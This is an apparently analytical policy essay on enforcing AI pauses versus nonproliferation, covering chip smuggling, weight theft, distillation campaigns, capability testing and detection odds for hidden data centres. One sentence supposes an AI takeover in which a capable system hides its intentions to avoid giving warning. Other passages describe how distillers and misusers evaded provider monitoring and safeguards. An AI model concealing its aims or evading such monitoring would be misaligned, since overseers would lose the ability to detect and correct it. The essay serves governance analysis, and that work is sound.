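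The most worrying allegations for anyone designing an inspection system are that people deceived the inspectors. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say that these were non-working dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. They also allege that people involved in the scheme swapped serial-number stickers the day before a Commerce Department inspection that December. If this is true, the inspectors found the right number of machines without detecting that they were the wrong ones. Location reports from the chips, or a test that made the servers do some work, would probably have been harder to fake.

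Prosecutors allege similar deception in other cases. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) alleges that he used false paperwork and shipped goods through third countries. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five American prosecutions. In Taiwan, prosecutors have charged nine people and allege that 74 of 130 servers in one batch entered China.

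Some users don't need to move the chips because they can use them over the internet. The *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the December hearing, cited reports of Chinese developers using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand this way. Customs officers have nothing to inspect in such cases. The only useful records are the data centre operator's, and they may name an intermediary rather than the real user.

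On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls this the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, whose critics accuse him of putting sales before security. Two bills with support from both parties, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, would add further controls. Nvidia plans to introduce tracking software called Fleet Intelligence, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*.

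The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls on AI chips, has few people to do it. BIS also polices exports of all other technologies with both civilian and military uses. Its enforcement arm had $87 million in fiscal year 2025. David Peters, who runs that arm, told Congress in February 2026 that "our resources are spread thin", according to The Hans India's *US vows tougher export control enforcement*. In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, testified that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*.

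The Trump administration has asked Congress to raise the bureau's total budget from $235 million to $450 million in fiscal year 2027. Enforcement would receive $301 million according to Kessler's testimony, or about $255 million according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The number of export control officers stationed abroad would rise from 25 to more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. Even then, the officers could visit only a small share of the places that receive controlled goods.

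These cases involve buyers with hundreds of millions of dollars to spend, but Hendrycks and colleagues are more worried about rogue actors. A terrorist group would have less money and fewer front companies, but it would also need far fewer chips. The servers allegedly diverted in the Super Micro case were worth about a thousand times as much as 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty for a pause would leave unmonitored. In most countries, a small buyer could get chips without breaking an export rule.

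The smuggling record also casts doubt on how well a pause could be enforced, since the draft treaty relies partly on the same sales records to find chips. American officials, however, are trying to control chips in countries whose governments may not want to help, and China's government has a clear interest in getting the chips. A government that had joined a pause, by contrast, would have agreed to search its own territory and let others check the results. If it cheated, its partners would face much the same problem as BIS does now.

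### Guarding the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues would have AI companies aim for security good enough to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who want to leak a model. Companies would restrict access to those who need it and vet new staff more thoroughly, and governments would share what they know about hackers and about employees whom other companies had fired as security risks. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect companies to keep their model weights from the most capable governments. They think this would take years of extreme effort and drive away much of the workforce, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies.

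An outside observer can test these defences by hiring people to try to break in. This gives some idea of how hard the weights would be to steal, but it can't show that nobody has already stolen them. The regime would also have to tolerate some spread to rival states, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider much less dangerous than public release.

One proposal is an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Regulators could easily detect a violation, because a developer can't publish a model secretly. But they would have to examine the model before publication, since they can't recall the copies afterwards. They would therefore need to know about capable models still in development, including in China, whose companies make the best open-weight models.

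The idea has powerful opponents. In 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred other companies signed an open letter supporting open-weight AI. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the dispute. Supporters argue that users only truly own a model if they can download it, and that criminals will get such models anyway, so everyone else should have them for defence. Some parts of the Trump administration dislike open weights because of China's lead, but they had not explicitly asked for a full ban when the post was written.

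Anthropic did not sign the letter. It said it supports open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". According to the post, the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so Anthropic's position could soon rule out the most capable ones. That depends on who decides which abilities are dangerous, and how they decide.

The blog's author expects open weights to prove unsustainable but opposes spending political effort on a ban now. He argues that misuse gives some warning, because an AI model that makes a biological attack twice as deadly will come before one that makes it a thousand times as deadly, and governments will act quickly after the first deaths. He contrasts this with an AI takeover, where a capable system would try to avoid giving any warning. The best objection, which he raises himself, is that biological attacks are so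 rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one while AI's help is still modest.

Another problem with waiting is that a ban imposed after an attack would stop new releases but leave the model used in the attack, and any others like it, on the computers of everyone who had downloaded them. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for hacking, where small attacks are common and defenders can fix weaknesses as they learn of them, than for pathogens.

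### Watching hosted models

When a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, scan questions and answers with automated filters, and ask for proof of identity before allowing sensitive work. Hendrycks and colleagues cite AI systems whose safeguards withstood tens of thousands of attempts to get around them before anyone succeeded. They also want governments to test these safeguards and to make developers partly liable for serious misuse.

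Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of what a developer can see. The company examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found roughly 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have contributed to weapons. One researcher was using Claude to study animal venoms in search of new painkillers, work that could also have produced incapacitating agents.

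Anthropic's biological filter let most of the venom work through, as the company intended. The filter is meant to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and it did that well. For advanced research, Anthropic concluded that no filter can reliably infer the user's intentions from the request, so the company also needs to know who the user is and which institution they work for.

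Identifying who is using a model is often hard. One account in the report belonged to a reseller who was passing along messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, criminals used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and the usage records would have pointed to the victim. Some state-linked users also exploited arrangements under which Anthropic keeps no record of the conversation. Requiring developers to retain records would make monitoring easier but would somewhat reduce everyone else's privacy.

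Developers can reduce the problem by giving only approved users access to their most capable models. Anthropic has withheld Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which have strong hacking abilities, from the general public. By September, it had seen no attempt to distil either model, whereas seven Chinese AI developers had run campaigns to distil its generally available models since February.

This is encouraging, though Anthropic can only report the attempts it noticed, and the restrictions had been in place for less than a year. A short list of named customers is much easier to check than millions of accounts. But the closer a restriction comes to the underlying ability, the more legitimate uses it prevents, which Anderljung and Hazell call the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". For example, hospitals and small software companies may need a strong model to find weaknesses in their systems but may not be on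 the list.

Some critics of chip controls think governments should concentrate on this kind of monitoring. Truth on the Market's *You Can't Export-Control the Future* argues that AI resembles malware more than uranium, and that the useful places to watch are cloud services, identity systems and the interfaces through which people use models. This is sensible advice for hosted models, but it is much less useful for open-weight models, which the article says should be encouraged for defence, because people who run a model on their own hardware don't go through any of those systems.

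### Distillation on an industrial scale

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Lawfare, Anthropic later told American lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total for May to July at more than 151 million exchanges, the largest such campaign it had measured.

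Anthropic recognised the early campaigns from shared internet addresses and from usage patterns that differed sharply from those of normal customers, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. The company's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Fox News that there was no immediate "silver bullet".

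A single developer also sees only part of the activity. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names six Chinese companies and describes how they spread requests across several American models, cloud providers and resellers so that no provider would notice the whole campaign. The agencies recommend that providers compare records. They also suggest watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and slightly altering the answers suspected copiers receive so that they are less useful for training.

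Providers would miss some of the data even if they shared all their records. Anthropic found that resellers often save their customers' conversations with American models without the customers' knowledge, and that AI developers buy them. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes this route as hard to stop because the original conversations may come from legitimate accounts. OpenAI had already complained about intermediaries in a 12 February letter to a congressional committee, which Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes.

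The accusations come from companies that compete with the accused and from a government that is trying to hold China back. China has rejected the accusations. The American companies are themselves accused of training on other people's work without permission. The agencies' advisory makes the claims somewhat more credible, but independent researchers can't check most of the evidence. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much ability a copier gained. Klein called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial", and Fox News reports that Anthropic could not measure them precisely.

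If the claims are broadly right, distillation weakens the case for relying on chip controls. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that gives the United States about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 percent. It also cites a Brookings observation that distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers come so close to the frontier despite this gap. Distilled models are also less safe than the originals, because training on Claude's answers does not copy the safeguards around Claude. If a developer publishes the weights of such a model, anyone can use the capabilities it learned from Claude.

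### Deciding which models have the capability

Regulators can't control any of these routes until they know which models to restrict, so they have to turn a phrase like "expert-level virologist" into a test with a pass mark. Hendrycks and colleagues think experts could assess the models by hand, and they want governments to take part in testing because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified.

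A test measures only what a model did for particular testers with the tools they had at the time. Later users may get more out of the model by connecting it to better software or, if they have the weights, by training it further on the subject the developer left out. In November 2025 Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that used AI agents to carry out cyberattacks with a high degree of autonomy. By September 2026 Anthropic had found every kind of attacker it investigated working in a similar way, and free software reproduced much of the setup. Some of this change came from better models, but better software can also make an old model more dangerous without any change to its weights.

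The developer of a hosted model can test it again and tighten its safeguards. Once the weights are public, this no longer helps, so the original test would have had to anticipate everything users might do with the model for as long as copies exist.

Anthropic's experiments with distillation suggest that regulators could not clear a model by checking that its training data contained nothing about weapons. A model trained on a frontier model's answers could help people reach dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the answers contained little about either subject. It seems to acquire general reasoning ability, which users can then apply to a forbidden problem.

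Tests can also overstate the danger. A model may answer examination questions about viruses well and still be unable to guide a novice through the laboratory work. Anthropic says controlled tests give only ambiguous evidence of dangerous biological use and that it added strong safeguards as a precaution. A government that required the same caution by law would restrict some harmless models, but if it waited for clear evidence, someone might publish a dangerous model's weights before it acted.

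Regulators could use training compute to decide which new models to examine first. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. But those tests measure general ability, and the correlation is least reliable for the models that a nonproliferation regime most needs to catch. A small model distilled from a larger one, or trained further on a dangerous subject, may have the forbidden ability even if its training used a modest amount of compute.

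Another option is to monitor the materials an attacker would need. Companies that make DNA to order already screen customers to avoid producing dangerous pathogens, and Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, expects such materials to stay controllable for longer than AI models. This approach works for biological weapons but has no close equivalent for hacking, which needs little more than a computer.

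A pause that caps training compute avoids much of this difficulty, because inspectors don't have to decide whether the resulting model could help a terrorist. But the cap also stops training runs that would have produced harmless models. Pauses that depend on capability don't avoid the difficulty. Amodei's capability thresholds, for example, would need much the same tests as a nonproliferation regime, and regulators would face the same arguments over where to set them.

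Chip counts can be wrong too, as the alleged dummy servers suggest, but an inspector who doubts a count can return and test whether the machines run. If a regulator doubts a model's test result, repeating the test with better tools still would not rule out that someone will later find a way to get the model to do more.

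## How likely a hidden violation is to be found in time

Finding a violation is useful only if someone can still do something about it. In the Super Micro case, American investigators uncovered the alleged smuggling, but the charges came too late to keep the servers out of China. Timing matters in comparing the two policies because someone who breaks a pause usually needs months or years to develop a dangerous system, while someone who steals a model may have one within an afternoon.

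### The nuclear inspectors' standard

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, defines timely detection as noticing by a set deadline that a "significant quantity" of nuclear material is missing. A significant quantity is roughly enough for a country to make a first bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to notice within one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium, which needs far more work before it can be used in a bomb.

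The deadlines only roughly match the time a country would need to turn each material into bomb parts. With pure metal this takes about 7 to 10 days, so a government could make the parts within the one-month deadline. The IAEA relies partly on deterrence, since a government that expects inspectors to catch it early may never start.

Inspectors need to find a hidden training run before the violator can build something more dangerous than the models people already have. The closest equivalent of a significant quantity is the compute cap, such as the draft treaty's 10^24 FLOP, but a run slightly over that cap would produce nothing new, because DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute. By the arithmetic given earlier, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, and an inspector who didn't know that the chips existed would have almost no chance of finding it in that time.

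The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited the country's centrifuges and uranium so that it would need about a year, instead of two or three months, to make enough material for a bomb. A pause with a low cap similarly lengthens the breakout time for AI, which is the time a violator would need to go well beyond today's frontier. Suppose this takes 300,000 chips for one year, in line with the estimate in the hardwired pause proposal. A violator with 100,000 similar chips would then need three years, and one with 10,000 would need thirty.

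These figures are much less certain than the ones for Iran. Nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous system, and a capable model can speed up research on its successor, whereas enriched uranium doesn't help anyone design a better centrifuge.

For a weights file, the significant quantity is one complete copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. An ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second could transfer that in a little over two hours, so whoever guards the file has hours at best to notice the theft. The thief also needs enough chips to run the model, but can then use it without further training.

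Developers can extend that deadline by limiting how fast data can leave a data centre. At one megabit per second, the same copy would take about three months. Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to keep weights inside a highly secure data centre and monitor it closely. This is harder for a company that runs its best model in dozens of places, and a limit on network traffic does not stop an employee from walking out with a drive.

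### How the chance of discovery builds up

A long project gives inspectors many chances to find it. If p is the chance of discovery in any one month, the project's chance of escaping notice is 1 − p for one month and (1 − p)^n for n months in a row. The chance that inspectors find it within n months is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance of discovery per month | Within 1 month | Within 12 months | Within 36 months |
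|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 11% | 30% |
| 5% | 5% | 46% | 84% |
| 10% | 10% | 72% | 98% |

If inspectors have a 5 percent chance each month of detecting a violation, they will probably find a three-year project before it ends, but they have less than a 0.2 percent chance of noticing a one-day theft while it is happening. Better inspectors would raise both chances, but no plausible improvement in the monthly rate would make them likely to catch the theft in progress.

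Nobody has measured p, the monthly chance of detection, for a hidden AI project, and the formula is too optimistic in some respects. It counts discovery in the final month as a success, but governments need time to confirm a suspicion, argue about it and act. If they need six months, only the first 18 months of a two-year project count, and the chance of timely detection at 5 percent a month falls from 71 to 60 percent. Baker and colleagues note that governments could save some of that time by presuming a violation when a country refuses to cooperate with inspectors, as they do in nuclear nonproliferation.

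The formula also overstates the cumulative chance of detection because it treats each month as independent, when concealment that works one month is likely to work the next. Suppose there is an even chance that a violator's methods defeat the inspectors completely, and an even chance that the inspectors will find the project at a rate of 10 percent a month. The average chance in the first month is still 5 percent. After three years, the cumulative chance is 49 percent instead of the 84 percent the formula gives, and it never passes 50 percent however long the inspectors continue. Repeating a method the violator has already evaded achieves little, so inspectors gain much more by adding one that would fail for different reasons.

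### Looking for hidden data centres

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small a secret facility must be to escape detection. They work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. They divide the enforcement of a limit on computing into three tasks: preventing the use of known chips to break the rules, keeping new chips under control, and finding hidden chips. As violations require less hardware, they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

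A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and releases all of it as heat. It needs large chillers or rows of cooling towers, which are unusual for a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. But at 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment is the same kind that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

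Koopmanschap and Barten also cite an image classifier, built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test set and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may well do better than this classifier.

Recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than finding it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how the research group Epoch AI maps American sites from public information. Epoch AI warns that some sites will be too obscure to appear in any news report, rumour or database, and it expects many sites below 100 megawatts to be less widely reported. Clymer's classifier began to fail at 10 megawatts, a tenth of that size. A government that could afford to search images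 of a rival's whole territory would depend less on tips, but it would be looking for sites that people were trying to hide.

The largest sites are easy to spot. Epoch AI used satellite images to measure OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 3.5 square kilometres and xAI's Colossus at about 0.39. These sites also take a long time to build, and in the United States their construction leaves dated records, such as the air-quality, water and building permits that Epoch AI uses to track progress. A government that wanted to hide a site would not publish its permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company announcements. But Baker and colleagues class satellite images among the less robust methods, useful as a supplement to their six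 layers.

Electricity records can also help inspectors find hidden data centres, because a data centre uses about the same amount of power at three in the morning as at noon. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Other businesses, such as cryptocurrency mines, also have flat demand. American officials have identified 137 of these mines, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts. An unusual power reading is therefore a reason to visit a site but doesn't prove a violation, and inspectors can get the records only if the local utility cooperates.

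All these figures assume that nobody is concealing the facility. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect sites near the upper end of that range to be difficult to hide. Sites of this size have more than enough compute for a training run over the draft treaty's cap. But if a significant advance takes 300,000 chip-years, the violator would still need at least three years to pass the frontier.

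### Counting chips instead

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips, which come through a narrow supply chain, to searching for buildings. Secret data centres may be hard to find. Developers are also getting better at making several distant sites work as one, so even a complete map of large buildings could miss a violation.

The existing stock of chips is the weak point. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these as well, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. Far fewer chips have a known location than a known owner. Epoch AI has located the facilities that house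 about 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large facilities.

A million chips is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. On the assumption above, a cluster that size could pass the frontier in under four months. The true figure for any single violator is surely much smaller, because the missing chips are spread over many countries and owners. But public records alone can't show this, so a pause would need the declarations and inspections that the draft treaty requires.

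A more optimistic estimate comes from Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a US–China deal to slow AI development under mutual monitoring. In a podcast summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of AI-relevant computing capacity is in large data centres that governments could declare. The remaining 1 percent, if hidden, would equal about 200,000 of today's chips. They add that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the monitored projects.

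This is a good argument for a slowdown, where a slow violator never catches up with the monitored projects because they keep advancing. It is weaker for a complete halt, since even a slow violator eventually passes projects that have stopped. A halt therefore depends more on finding the hidden project at some point, but it also gives inspectors more years to find it.

Chip smuggling suggests how much can go unnoticed. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases account for about 300,000. If the central estimate is right, journalists and prosecutors had found fewer than half of the chips, often after delivery. A pause would add inspections and mandatory registers that American officials don't have today, but it would not undo earlier smuggling,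 and a government that expected to sign a treaty could set chips aside beforehand.

### Training across many small sites

A violator could also try to avoid having a large site by spreading a training run over thousands of small ones. The draft treaty forbids this, since its registration rule counts networked chips as one cluster. But the rule would be hard to enforce because the owner of each site could deny any connection with the rest.

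*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a later study by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft treaty, examines this weakness by simulating training over internet connections. The simulation uses results from published experiments to predict the quality of models trained on larger networks than anyone has tried. The treaty's original registration rule counted only computing capacity. Based on the simulation, MIRI added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, so fewer chips can sit unregistered at each site. The change nearly doubled a violator's cost of training a frontier-scale model and required five times as many sites.

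The number of sites matters more than the doubled cost, because a government breaking a treaty over something it thinks will determine the balance of power may be willing to pay double. MIRI expects the network to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one to set it up and maintain it. If each site has a one in 100,000 chance of being discovered in a given month, inspectors have about a 70 percent chance of finding at least one within a year when there are 10,000 sites, and over a 99 percent chance when there are 50,000.

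Discovering one site would not necessarily expose the network, since a violator can disguise the traffic between sites. MIRI expects inspections to turn up evidence linking one site to others, whistleblowers to come forward, and few chips to remain available after the initial round-up. It concludes that such an operation is "highly unlikely" to stay secret. This is plausible for a frontier-scale run, but MIRI designed the treaty, and the simulation extrapolates well beyond the experiments it is based on.

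A violator might rent chips instead of buying them and split the work into pieces that each look too small to matter. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, by Seferis and Fist, finds that cloud companies could probably detect this from information they can realistically collect about their customers. Such detection helps against a private group, but much less against a state that owns the cloud company.

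Inspectors are far more likely to find a hidden violation in time at sites they already know about. Choussat and Khoja compare running an unapproved training job under their whole-lab inspection to taking off from a runway without the air-traffic controller seeing the plane.

### What Iraq and the Soviet Union kept hidden

Staff may also expose a violation, and the risk grows with the size of the project. If each person who knows about it has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it in a given month, the monthly chance of exposure is about 5 percent for a team of 50 and 63 percent for a staff of 1,000. Yet at least two governments have kept programmes with thousands of employees secret for long periods, which would be very unlikely if these odds applied to them.

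Iraq had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors visited its declared nuclear sites about twice a year through the 1980s. The treaty's safeguards concentrated on material that Iraq had declared, while Iraq was working on several ways to enrich uranium at places the inspectors didn't see, some of them in the same complex as the declared reactors. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the United Nations gave them much wider powers and a defector told them what to look for. The equipment they found included calutrons, electromagnetic machines that the United States had used in the 1940s and that most experts considered obsolete.

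The secret work had gone on for about nine years. If the chance of discovery had been 5 percent per month, the project would have had less than a 1 in 200 chance of staying hidden that long, so the monthly chance was probably much lower.

Inspectors might also have been too late to catch a violation at an Iraqi site they knew well. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to take highly enriched uranium out of its inspected reactor fuel and build one bomb within months. Inspectors visited about every six months, so they might have learned that the fuel was missing only when the bomb was nearly finished. The war stopped the work before then. In 1997 the IAEA adopted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors in the countries that accept it more information, access to more places and the right to take environmental samples that can reveal undeclared work.

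The Soviet Union hid a larger violation for longer. It signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development of biological weapons but doesn't provide for inspections. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical business, as part of a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some outside scientists believed them. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. The West got its first detailed account of the programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Biopreparat had been operating for about 15 years by then. If the chance of detection were 5 percent a month, a secret would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting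 that long.

Both cases show that even a program with a large staff may not leak when the state controls travel and the press and punishes people who talk. Sverdlovsk also shows that other governments can suspect a violation for a decade without getting proof they will act on.

The Soviet and Iraqi cases are a poor guide to how soon a violation of a pause would be found. No inspectors were looking for Soviet biological weapons, and those in Iraq had little authority beyond the declared sites. A biological weapons laboratory also looks much like a vaccine laboratory, whereas a hundred thousand AI chips would be easier to detect because they need a power station's worth of electricity and come from a handful of suppliers. These cases do suggest that the monthly chance of discovery can be very low when a regime relies on declarations and loyal staff don't talk, so a pause would need the right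 to inspect undeclared sites from the start. The draft treaty grants that right, subject to the American and Chinese vetoes.

### Secret research

Much work on better algorithms needs so few chips that satellites, power records and chip registers are little help in finding it. With only a dozen people involved, the chance that one of them reports it is also small. Scher treats detecting covert projects as a separate task from monitoring organisations that have declared themselves.

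Research progress also has no obvious measure. Inspectors can tell when a training run has passed 10^24 FLOP, but not whether a research team is 60 percent of the way to a breakthrough, because the team doesn't know either. Without such a measure, inspectors can't set a deadline for finding hidden research.

Research can also shorten the time available for detecting other violations. Suppose a secret team finds a method that needs a tenth of the computation. The violator with 100,000 hidden chips could then finish its training run in less than four months instead of three years. If the chance of detection is 5 percent a month, the chance of catching the run before it finishes drops from 84 percent to about 17 percent.

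The violator still has to acquire and install chips, and could be detected while doing so. Large tests of the new method would probably add some delay. But a regime that counts only the months of training would badly overestimate the time it has to find a violation. If the team publishes its method, the publication can't be undone, and every other violator can use the method too. A pause shares this weakness with a rule about weights.

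### When someone has copied the weights

A thief may finish copying a model file before the developer's security staff have read the first alert. Staff can then find out what happened, close the security gap and warn the government. They can't undo the theft, because the thief can make another copy in minutes and no one can check that every copy has been deleted.

In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them on a public forum as a file-sharing link. Meta and the public found out almost immediately, and Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the model stayed in circulation. LLaMA was not dangerous by today's standards. If a model that could help a novice make a pathogen leaked in the same way, the authorities would know almost immediately but be unable to take it out of circulation.

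The incentive to steal AI is growing. *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (Lohn, 2026), given to a US commission on relations with China, argues that China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently. Leading models now offer an advantage in cyberattacks, and outsiders cannot try Anthropic's Mythos, so a government that wants to know what it can do has to steal it. The companies also hold lists of thousands of newly discovered software weaknesses, which are worth stealing in themselves. By this reasoning, the restrictions that seem to have protected Mythos from distillation also give a well-equipped intelligence service more reason to try to steal the weights.

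The violations that are finished within hours are mainly thefts, leaks and open releases. Some other ways of acquiring a capability take longer. Distillation is slow enough that a developer has some chance to act while it is still going on, as Anthropic tried to do with the campaign it attributes to Alibaba. A group that trains its own model can be detected at any point during the training. A criminal who misuses a hosted model loses access once the developer notices, but keeps any information he has already obtained.

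### Stopping a run and recalling a file

Inspectors who find a forbidden training run in a declared data centre can stop it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if all chips are in controlled facilities, an operator can cut the power to a whole building from a single point. The authorities also have to delete the partly trained weights, since developers save these regularly during training and could otherwise resume the run somewhere else. If the authorities succeed, the violator has used a great deal of money and electricity and gained nothing. A month's delay in detection therefore does little harm when the violation is a three-year project, but it may defeat the purpose of the rule when the violation is a theft of weights.

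An open release that violates nonproliferation is easier to detect than a hidden data centre that violates a pause, because the release is public at once. But early detection doesn't help much when thousands of people may have downloaded the file by the time a regulator has opened it.

The advantage of a pause lasts only until the first hidden project succeeds. A covert training run can finish without anyone noticing, leaving the violator with the weights of a model beyond the limit. The authorities enforcing the pause then face the same difficulty as they would after a theft of weights. They may have to find every copy, in a country that has already shown it can hide a data centre. The violator can also use the new model for further research, which might make the next step faster and require fewer people who could reveal it.

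The harm from stolen weights also depends on how far they spread. If a single government steals them, guards them well and doesn't share them, terrorist groups still don't have the capability, whereas a public leak makes the weights available to anyone. An intelligence agency that discovers the theft early can't reverse it, but may still have time to prepare defences before others get the model, or to persuade the thief not to publish it.

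## How falling costs weaken both restraints

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less training compute, so a limit that stops a violator this year may not stop the same violator in three years. The times given so far for a hidden training run assume that a dangerous model will keep needing about as much compute as it does now, which is unlikely. Falling compute requirements weaken both restraints, but a pause might slow the fall, while nonproliferation lets the research behind it continue.

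### Why the best model costs more and last year's costs less

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold each year. If that continues until 2030, such models could use roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today's.

Better methods don't reduce this spending, because a leading company that learns to train its current model with a third of the compute usually uses all its chips to train a better model instead. A company with a third as many chips can then use the same method to match the current model. Chips also become better value. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year as it did the year before.

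The compute needed to match an earlier model can fall quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, though it labels the figure speculative. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly an eleventh as much. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), an overall measure of what models can do, Kimi K2.5 scores 148 and GPT-5 scores 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling its Claude models, and distillation may explain part of the reduction in compute.

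### How fast the cost falls

Suppose a capability takes C FLOP of training today, and r is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Then:

compute needed after t years = C / r^t

If r is 3, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. After 4.2 years it will take 10^24, a hundredth of the original amount. These figures depend heavily on r, and researchers' estimates of r differ by a factor of twenty.

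The figure people quote most often is about 3, from Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started with an equation that predicts a language model's error, L, from its number of weights, N, and its amount of training data, D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues treated each year of progress as if it enlarged both the model and its data. They fitted the adjusted equation to models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months.

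The compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, based on results in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, an Epoch AI paper from December 2025. The paper puts different models on a common scale, on which capability rises by about 0.168 units each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Better methods add another 0.297 units a year even if compute stays the same. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6. Estimates of this yearly factor from three separate families of models ranged from 1 to 50, and the central estimate for frontier models alone was 9.

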